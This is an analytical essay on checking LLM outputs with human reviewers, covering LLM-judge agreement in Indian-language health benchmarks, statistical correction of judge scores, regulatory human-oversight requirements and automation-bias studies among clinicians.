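Human labels must come from people who can judge the dimension being labelled. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot for Samiksha, in which native speakers graded answers to 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. These workers felt confident about clarity and relevance but found accuracy hard to assess. GPT-4o's scores correlated weakly with theirs on both accuracy (0.16) and helpfulness (0.09). The low helpfulness correlation counts against GPT-4o as an evaluator, because users are good judges of what helps them. The accuracy correlation is harder to interpret because the workers were unsure themselves, so clinicians would have to label accuracy.

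For the full study, Bhat and colleagues dropped the accuracy question and instead asked workers whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it. Non-experts can answer this honestly, and their responses are useful. But workers may trust a wrong answer, so the question can't replace a clinician's check.

Agreement between non-experts doesn't establish that an answer is medically sound. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators without clinical training compared pairs of answers to 120 queries and preferred the same one for 110, which shows only that they liked the same answers. LLM judges agreed with them less often, and the researchers sensibly concluded that the judges should complement people.

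Experts also disagree, more on some questions than on others. Two doctors checked the test questions for *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual health benchmark. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.85 for questions about stereotypes and toxicity, but lower for some that tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A team should keep each person's labels as well as the majority verdict, because a split vote may mean that the rubric is vague or that the reviewers hold different opinions.

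People's verdicts also depend on how the team asks for them. In Samiksha, GPT-5 came last of 14 models when workers scored answers one at a time, but second when they chose the better of two. The scoring form listed faults such as excessive length and poor word choice. Workers may have marked more of these faults in GPT-5's long answers but still found more of what they wanted in them. Since a judge can't match both rankings, the right method depends on whether the team is deciding if a chatbot is good enough to launch, which suits scoring, or choosing between models, which suits pairwise comparison.

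Labels from non-experts are fairly cheap. Workers in the pilot earned 20 rupees per evaluation task. At that rate, two people could grade 200 answers for 8,000 rupees, or about $90 at the time. But paying per task rewards speed, and workers were also asked to record a spoken explanation for every rating, which they found slow. The full study kept the recording for only one question. Paying by the hour would give graders less reason to rush.

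Experts are harder to find. *HealMed* took two years to build, and its researchers could not recruit enough clinicians to check the judge in every language. The civil society organisations that advised both Samiksha studies worked without pay, and they are unlikely to keep doing so if every new model requires more of their time.

### Correcting the judge's average

When a judge is imperfect, human labels can still correct its overall score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual dilemma. A small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model labels gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

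estimate = judge's mean over all answers + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the audited answers

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 Kannada answers and passes 92% of them. People then audit 200 answers chosen at random, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 158 | 2 | 160 |
| People fail | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

People pass 80% of the audited answers and the judge passes 92%, so the mean difference is −12 percentage points. Applying that difference to the 92% gives a corrected pass rate of 80%.

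The precision depends on how much the difference varies from answer to answer. It is −1 for the 26 answers that only the judge passed, +1 for the 2 that only people passed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 28/200 − 0.12², or 0.1256. The judge's own pass rate has a variance of 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.0736, but this hardly matters because it is spread over 10,000 answers. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1256/200 + 0.0736/10,000) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

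The 200 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 80%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 5.5 points. To reach 4.9 points without the judge, people would have to grade about 252 answers. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce the number of answers people have to grade by about 52.

The judge helps so little because its 28 disagreements with people are hard to predict. If it passed a few too many answers but otherwise agreed with people, the correction would remove the error while adding little to the margin of error. If it passed 82% and disagreed with people on only 8 of the 200 answers, the margin would fall to 2.9 points, and people alone would need about 750 labels to match that. If it passed 92% regardless of quality, it would disagree with people on about 50 answers and the margin would rise to 6.7 points, so the team would do better to ignore it.

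PPI++, a 2024 refinement that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites, avoids this by giving a weak judge less weight. With the best weight and a very large number of model-graded answers, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with human labels. The first four rows below use the correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, described in the previous section.

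| Judge | Correlation with people | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Community-health answers | 0.09 | Under 1% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 6% |
| Task quality | 0.42 | 18% |
| The worked example | 0.50 | 25% |
| A judge that halves the work | 0.71 | 50% |

Training a judge on human labels helps, but not enough to save much human labeling. Mukherjee and colleagues tried several methods on the health answers, and the best raised the correlation from an average of 0.08 to 0.18, which would save about 3% of the labels.

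The correction applies only to the average. In the example, people would fail about 1,300 of the 9,200 answers that the judge passed, and the method doesn't identify which ones. The audit must also cover each language separately. If the 200 labels were split evenly among five languages, the margin for each would be about 11 points, too wide to show whether the answers in any one language were safe.

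### Which verdicts to audit

People should read some of the answers that the judge accepts, as well as those it rejects. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to test questions that a model translated into Indian languages. After other automated steps scored and repaired the translations, native speakers read every translation that still scored below 98 and a random 20% of those that passed.

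People read a fifth of the translations the judge had accepted and found 26.9% of them invalid, so the high pass mark had given little protection. The judge also repeatedly rejected some translations, 45% of which were acceptable. If people had read only the rejected translations, they would have concluded that the judge was too strict and missed the larger problem of invalid translations being accepted. The released benchmark includes their corrections, but if the sample was representative, about one in five of all the accepted translations is still faulty. With an error rate this high, people should check the remaining accepted translations too.

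A team that samples this way has to weight the results, counting each accepted translation in the sample five times and each rejected one once. A simple average over everything people read would give the rejected translations too much influence.

*IndicSafe* (2026) tested whether models respond safely in South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them, or 5%. The researchers balanced the sample across languages, models and types of harm, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Agreement between GPT-4o and people averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. That is respectable, and the balanced sample is a good design, but we can't tell from an average which languages GPT-4o may handle alone, because a kappa of 0.8 in one language and 0.46 in another would also average 0.63.

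An audit can also show where people are needed. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, every time the Telugu reviewer rejected a label, the judge had called the reply a refusal but the reviewer said the model had complied. People could therefore check only the Telugu replies labelled as refusals and leave the rest to the judge, apart from an occasional sample in case the pattern changes.

Work can also be divided by stage. Hamna and colleagues suggest that LLM judges rank large numbers of models while people check the most important or risky decisions. In their pilot, GPT-4o and the workers both ranked Llama-3.1 last of three models, but the workers ranked Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. On this evidence, an LLM judge can help discard the worst models, and people should choose among the rest.

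### Judges checked only in English

Many developers check a model judge in English because English labels already exist. A widely quoted study from 2023 found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 85% of English chatbot comparisons. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a project that translated the same test into Arabic and relied on the English figure, without checking any of the Arabic verdicts against a person's.

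Testing judge models only in English can lead a team to choose the wrong one. In work by Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025), which the survey includes, an OpenAI model was the best judge in English, with Qwen and Llama models 6 to 8 percentage points behind. In the other European languages, Qwen was slightly ahead of the OpenAI model, and Llama trailed by 8 to 16 points. A team that tested only in English would have seen little difference between Qwen and Llama.

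Translated English questions may not be a fair test either. *HealMed* compared the judge's scores on machine-translated questions with its scores on versions that medical experts had revised. Scores were lower on the revised versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The differences were small, at most 0.15 points on a five-point scale, but they suggest that the judge may give higher scores to the literal wording of a translation. Questions that users wrote in their own language are a better basis for the table.

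### When a model changes

Each cell's result holds for one judge, one set of instructions and one kind of answer, so the team needs to retest when any of these changes. Testing a new judge takes little work, because the team can run it on the stored answers and compare its verdicts with the labels it already has. Mukherjee and colleagues tested newer judges this way, using Pariksha's labels from 2024.

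A new answering model requires fresh labels because it makes different mistakes. A judge that recognised a weak model's gibberish may miss a strong model's subtler errors. The service also needs fresh labels when it adds a language or starts receiving different kinds of questions. Watts and colleagues similarly planned to repeat Pariksha at regular intervals because the models for Indian languages kept changing.

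The team should keep its labelled answers private. Slides shown at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, advise against releasing a benchmark whose results will inform important decisions. A judge trained on the published labels will do well on the retest without getting any better at grading new answers.

It also helps to know when the judge has changed, because a company may update a commercial model on its own schedule. Samiksha's researchers avoided this by running open models on their own machines, which also kept down the cost of more than a million verdicts. The judge in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also ran locally, and it gave identical labels in two runs on the same 500 replies.

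The answers can drift even if the judge doesn't change, so people should keep checking a small random sample. In the worked example, the judge and the graders disagreed on 14% of answers, so graders who read 50 answers a month in that cell should find about seven disagreements. If the disagreement rate hasn't changed, they would find 13 or more less than 2% of the time. That makes 13 a reasonable trigger for a retest, and people should take over the cell until the retest is done. A table with ten such cells needs up to 500 labels a month, or about half that if graders score two dimensions each time they read an answer.

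## Do human checks catch the errors that the rules expect them to catch?

Laws and company policies increasingly allow risky uses of AI on the condition that a competent person reviews the output. This protects patients only if reviewers notice errors, but their work is rarely audited. Several experiments have measured how often reviewers notice errors, usually by deliberately giving them faulty advice.

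### What the rules require

The most detailed requirement is in the European Union's AI Act. The current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. It is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

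These duties don't apply yet. They were postponed by an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including some in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Outside Europe, Uganda and South Africa are among the countries that already have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). That paper also warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. For example, an inspector can check that a screen has an override button but can't see whether a tired reviewer is still aware of her own bias.

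Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. This seems right, because a software company can warn a hospital about it, but the hospital decides whether its surgeons check answers at a desk or between operations.

The World Health Organization's non-binding 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images and sound as well as text, recommends training health workers to avoid automation bias. It also suggests "human oversight colleges", in which professionals and patients would help ensure that hospitals use new models appropriately.

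AI companies also set their own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with authority to change individual medical advice to "meaningfully review" it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. General information is exempt. A chatbot built on Anthropic's models could therefore explain cataract surgery without review, but it could not give a patient an interpretation of their symptoms before a doctor had checked it.

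OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, leave the timing of human checks more open. They forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. CataractBot, which runs on an OpenAI model and answers before a surgeon checks, might comply, depending on what "appropriate" means.

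Under the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic may leave out both if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed this as existing law in August. The exemption makes sense if the review is careful, but if it is cursory, the patient gets neither the warning nor a real check. Anthropic's rule is safer on this point because patients must be told that AI was involved even when a professional has reviewed the advice.

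### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies require, because they accept wrong recommendations, override right ones and are poor at telling the two apart. He argues that the promise of oversight also does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to correct it.

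Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan.

Some overseers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

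Green's evidence may also apply less to text, because much of it concerns scores that predict what someone will do. A judge who sees "high risk" can't look up the right answer, but a doctor who reads that a patient should wait ten days before washing her hair can compare this with the hospital's leaflet or the doctor's own practice. Text should therefore be easier to check than a prediction, at least where the reviewer has the source and time to consult it.

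Human review may also be worth keeping even if reviewers miss most errors, because a named person can hear a complaint, explain a decision and switch the system off. Green doesn't deny this, and his proposal allows for human involvement. His argument is strong against rules that treat a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, but much weaker where somebody has measured what share of errors the reviewers catch.

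### Who takes the blame for a checked error?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studies what happens to the reviewer when a check fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

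CataractBot's surgeons don't see the sentences that GPT-4 writes from their corrections or the translations that patients read. If one of these is wrong, the record still shows a doctor's approval.

Contracts can also make the person who checks the output responsible for errors. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of whatever reaches the patient. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to protect themselves from claims. The terms show whom the company expects to answer for an error, but a court need not let them decide what the company owes an injured patient.

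Clinicians in California are in a similar position. The state's governor signed AB 1979, a law on AI in health care, on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). An earlier draft had said that no clinical decision could rest solely on a system's output. By July, the bill had dropped that rule and only required employers to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals could still use independent judgement. The governor vetoed AB 2575 the same day. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), that bill dealt with protection for clinicians who override a system and with responsibility when they don't. Clinicians can therefore still disagree with a system, but they lack the protection that would have made it safer to do so.

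Elish's critics can fairly reply that a professional who accepts the power to override should also accept some responsibility. If nobody were responsible for a missed error, reviewers would have less reason to look for one, and patients would have nobody to complain to. This argument is stronger for a salaried surgeon with a desk and access to the notes than for an unpaid reviewer with a phone. The nurse-midwives' fear that ASHABot's records would count against them was reasonable.

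The World Health Organization suggests separating compensation from blame, so that injured patients can claim however hard it is to say who was at fault. It asks governments to consider no-fault compensation funds and strict liability, under which developers, providers and deployers would pay for harm without proof of negligence. Part of the guidance is out of date because it discusses a proposed EU directive on AI liability that the European Commission has since withdrawn, but the principle is sound. A patient could recover her losses while the hospital asks separately whether the reviewer saw the final text, had time to read it and was free to reject it. If none of these was true, the reviewer shouldn't be blamed.

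### What reviewers do with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

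The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' analysis of AB 1979 quotes the bill's author on a 2023 study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. The figures match *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing problems from written cases. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with an ordinary AI model and fell by 11 with a deliberately biased one, which, for example, always suggested heart failure if the patient was obese.

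Jabbour and colleagues also showed some clinicians an explanation, which was the X-ray with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted. The highlighting could have revealed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Accuracy still fell by 9 points with explanations, and the improvement over having no explanation was small enough to be due to chance. This matters for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers being able to interpret the output.

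*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that comes closer to the systems in this field, because its doctors worked with a language model. The 44 doctors each worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half got sound advice throughout, and the rest got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All were free to ignore the advice.

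The doctors given sound advice scored 85% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained faulty advice, so if it didn't affect scores on the other half, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The World Health Organization recommends roughly this kind of training, but it evidently isn't enough by itself.

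The trial was small, used written cases and gave doctors a model with a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors might become suspicious of a model that is wrong half the time, so the trial may understate how readily they follow a more reliable one. The trial also compared good advice with partly bad advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have been better off with no model.

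Messages to patients seem no easier to check. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary-care doctors answer simulated patient messages, most of which came with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. In California, a clinic could send those messages without the AI disclaimer because a licensed provider had read them.

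The study was a simulation. Doctors may take more care with a real patient, but they may also be more hurried. The result also casts doubt on using edit rates to judge quality, because the doctors who missed the errors changed few outputs, just as Shiksha Copilot's teachers and CataractBot's surgeons did.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

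People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Apparently, people could tell when to rely on themselves only if they were already good at the task. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, though few of the experiments tested the latter.

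These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used narrow systems that classify images or predict outcomes. Models have improved greatly since then, so the discouraging case, in which the model is better than its reviewer at the average question, is now more common. Reviewers may also give better models less attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

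An override can still be valuable if the reviewer has information the model lacks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Of those 100 answers, 60 lack a local or patient-specific fact, such as the surgeon's own waiting period or the patient's allergy, and the other 40 contain general medical errors. The invented figures below compare two ways of reviewing the answers.

| | Reviewer overrides whenever she disagrees | Reviewer overrides only when she knows a fact the model lacked |
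|---|---|---|
| Answers missing a local fact (60) | Fixes 45 | Fixes 45 |
| Other wrong answers (40) | Fixes 10 | Fixes 0 |
| Right answers (900) | Spoils 63 | Spoils 9 |
| Right answers after review | 892 | 936 |

In the first column, the reviewer fixes more than half of the errors and still leaves patients slightly worse off, because she spoils 7% of the right answers. The change in the share of right answers is

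e × c − (1 − e) × s

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and s is the share of right answers she spoils. With an error rate of 10% and 55% of errors fixed, she does more harm than good once she spoils more than 6.1% of right answers. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to 1.1%. A reviewer whose overrides helped with last year's model could therefore be making this year's answers worse without changing anything about how she works.

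The formula seriously oversimplifies by counting every error equally. Correcting one tenfold error in a penicillin dose matters more than avoiding dozens of unnecessary changes to dietary advice. A hospital should therefore weight errors by the harm they could do, and may decide to use a reviewer even if they are too cautious about doses. But caution can also do harm, such as when a reviewer deletes a correct warning.

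There is evidence that human checkers are useful because of the extra facts they have. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its prediction did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work on it together.

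A companion trial by Qazi's group in Pakistan supports the same conclusion. Doctors who could use GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for doctors with only conventional resources. GPT-4o alone scored even higher, but the doctors outscored it in about three in ten cases, often when the case contained a contextual warning sign that the model had not weighed properly.

A reviewer can supply missing facts only if she knows them. The surgeon who operated on a CataractBot patient knows which lens the patient received and when the follow-up visit should be. A physician who reads only the transcript of a chat with AMIE, Google's interviewing system, has little information that wasn't available to the model, and in that trial physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. It would help if reviewers stated the missing fact whenever they overrode an answer. If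 they state the same fact for several overrides, it probably belongs in the knowledge base, and the remaining overrides are easier to audit.

### Can reviewers keep the skill to review?

A reviewer who relies on a model for years may lose the knowledge she needs to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

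A fall of 6 percentage points is large, since missed adenomas can develop into cancer, but it is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. The study was observational, and the patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did more examinations after the software arrived, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found before it arrived, so something else had probably changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, although they could lose a habit of close attention that quickly.

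People who start out with a model may never acquire the skill to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which they would need to do to check an AI's work. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

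Programming is very different from midwifery, and the quiz came straight after the task, but the finding is still a warning for health programmes that give models to newly trained staff, who may later supervise other people's use of them. A model need not have this effect. AI Consult comments on decisions that a clinical officer has already made, and officers who used it began to make fewer mistakes before it could warn them. A tool that criticises someone's work may teach them something that they would not learn from a tool that does the work for them, though nobody has compared the two directly in the same clinic.

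### Planting errors

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as a model improves, because they have less reason to expect them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this problem in people looking for a tool among other objects in an image. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

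Airports try to keep screeners from missing rare threats by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images of luggage. The screener learns at once whether the threat was false, and the airport learns how many of the inserted threats each screener catches. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. People also raised more false alarms, so a programme that plants errors in AI output should also track how many good answers reviewers reject.

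CataractBot's hospital could do this with little of its experts' time. Its experts checked about 75 answers a week in the larger deployment. If the system added one invented patient question with a faulty answer each week, experts would see 52 in a year and, at 20 seconds each, spend about 17 minutes on them in total. If they caught 39, the hospital could estimate its catch rate at 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the green tick is a meaningful sign of accuracy, but each of the seven experts would have seen only seven or eight planted errors, too few to judge them individually.

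The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a plausible but wrong number of days or an omitted warning, because those test what the reviewer has to notice. The hospital would learn little from planting an absurd answer about needles and lenses. Experts should know in advance that the system sometimes tests them, because secret tests could make them feel deceived and expecting an occasional planted error gives them a reason to keep reading.

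Training people on failures may also help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. The difference between seeing a failure and hearing about one may also explain why the AI course in Pakistan offered so little protection.

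### Asking for an independent first judgement

A reviewer can also commit to her own answer before she sees the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. But people liked them least, and they mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

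Among professionals, the benefit is less clear. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. In the earlier formula, a first judgement may raise both the share of errors reviewers fix and the share of good answers they spoil.

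In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 American clinicians, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if clinicians diagnose a case before or after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who diagnosed first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, so this trial gives no reason to require clinicians to diagnose first to improve average accuracy. Diagnosing first may still be worthwhile where a model's errors are dangerous and the reviewer is better than the model.

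Writing an answer before seeing the model's also takes time. Surgeons in the experiment on CataractBot's questions needed 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch, while a doctor in the pilot estimated 15 to 20 seconds to check one. If every review began with a written answer, the model would save no time. A hospital could instead hide the model's answer for one question in 20, have a doctor write one, and compare the two. This would give the hospital a regular sample of judgements that the model hadn't influenced and keep its doctors in practice.

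### Telling reviewers how they did

Most reviewers never learn which errors they missed. In health care, feedback generally improves practice, but modestly. *Audit and Feedback*, a Cochrane review (Ivers et al., 2012), covered 140 randomised trials in which professionals received a summary of their own performance. Their adherence to recommended practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points, and by 16 points or more in a quarter of comparisons. Feedback worked best when initial performance was poor, when a supervisor or colleague gave it more than once, and when it included a target and a plan. Penda's coaching, which made officers respond to more of AI Consult's red alerts, fits this pattern.

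Those trials mostly measured whether doctors followed guidelines. A reviewer's task is harder because she must reject bad answers without rejecting good ones. If she were judged only on errors caught or only on answers approved, she could score well by rejecting or approving everything without reading it. She therefore needs to know both how many of the planted errors she caught and how often she overrode an answer that was already good enough. A colleague can estimate the second figure by checking a small sample of her overrides.

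The feedback should go to the reviewer privately, especially if she already fears that a record of her answers could be used against her. It should also come quickly and include the faulty passage, because she can't learn from a quarterly percentage that she tends to overlook doses in translated replies. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload, and the hospital should change that before it coaches anyone.

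## How should scarce expert time be spent, and is it fair to make users wait?

Feedback makes each check more useful, but most services for underserved users have too few experts to check every answer. They have to choose which answers an expert checks and whether users must wait for the check. Both choices depend on how useful a check is.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a service holds an answer back until an expert has checked it. Compared with sending the answer unchecked, the expected benefit is

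V = p × c × H − (1 − p) × s × G − D − T

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- c and s, as before, are the chances that the reviewer fixes a wrong answer and spoils a right one.
- H is the harm that a wrong answer does.
- G is the harm that a spoiled answer does.
- D is what the delay costs the user.
- T is the cost of the expert's time, including the other people she could have helped.

Holding the answer back for review is worthwhile when V is above zero. Suppose we assign these invented penalties: 100 points for a wrong answer, 50 for a right answer that the reviewer spoils, 3 for the delay and 1 for the expert's time. The reviewer fixes 60% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the review prevents 3 points of harm on average but adds about 5 points in penalties, so the service should send the answer at once. If the chance is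 15%, the review prevents 9 points of harm and adds about the same penalties, so waiting is better. The two sides balance when the chance of error is a little over 8%.

The service could also have the expert check after release. Let r be the share of the harm that a late correction still prevents. Leaving spoiled answers aside, holding back is better than correcting later only if

p × c × H × (1 − r) > D

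For the answer with a 15% chance of being wrong, that means a late correction would have to prevent less than two-thirds of the harm.

### Choosing 200 answers out of 1,000

Suppose the service gets 1,000 questions a week and the model answers 50 of them wrongly. Experts have time to check 200 answers and catch 60% of the errors in the answers they check.

| Answers the experts check | Wrong answers among them | Errors caught | Errors that reach users |
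|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| 200 chosen by a risk flag | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| All 1,000, if they had time | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The flag triples the number of errors experts catch in the same amount of time. Checking only the flagged fifth of answers catches 60% of the errors that checking every answer would catch. Given the costs above, the flagged answers are worth holding back for review, because 15% of them are wrong. Only 2.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so users should get those immediately.

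But the flag misses 20 wrong answers, and experts can't discover this by reading only flagged answers, so some checks have to be random. If the experts spend 180 checks on flagged answers and 20 on a random sample of the rest, they catch 16 or 17 errors a week instead of 18. Over a year, the random sample grows to about 1,000 answers, in which they find about 17 errors. If they catch 60% of planted errors, the sample contains about 28. If many of the 17 concern the same vaccine or dialect, the team can start flagging answers that involve it. Experts can do the random checks after release, so nobody has to wait for them.

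The flag should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do as well as the chance of error, and urgency should be treated separately. Each of the three questions below has an invented 10% chance of a wrong answer, and the other costs are the same as before.

| Farmer's question | Harm if wrong (H) | Cost of delay (D) | Value of holding back (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should I sow maize? | 20 | 1 | −1.7 |
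| How much pesticide should I mix per litre? | 200 | 5 | +5.1 |
| My cow is bloated and can't stand. What should I do? | 200 | 50 | −39.9 |

A wrong answer about the cow is as harmful as one about the pesticide, but the cow may die while the farmer waits. As with danger signs in pregnancy, the service should immediately send pre-approved emergency advice and alert a person, even if it has flagged the question as risky.

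### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a similar problem in machines that read printed characters distorted by poor printing or equipment noise. In one version, the designer sets a penalty for each possible decision in advance, and the machine minimises the expected penalty. In the other, the designer fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject, and the machine makes as few errors as possible on the rest. The second version suits a service with time for exactly 200 checks.

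The best rule for rejecting became known as Chow's rule, after Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In the form given by Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, the machine rejects a character if

P(class) < 1 − t for every possible class

Here t is the penalty for rejecting a character, on a scale where a mistake has a penalty of 1. Suppose a machine assigns a mark a 70% probability of being the letter O, 25% of being a zero and 5% of being a Q. Answering "O" has an expected penalty of 0.3. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, the machine should pass the mark to a person.

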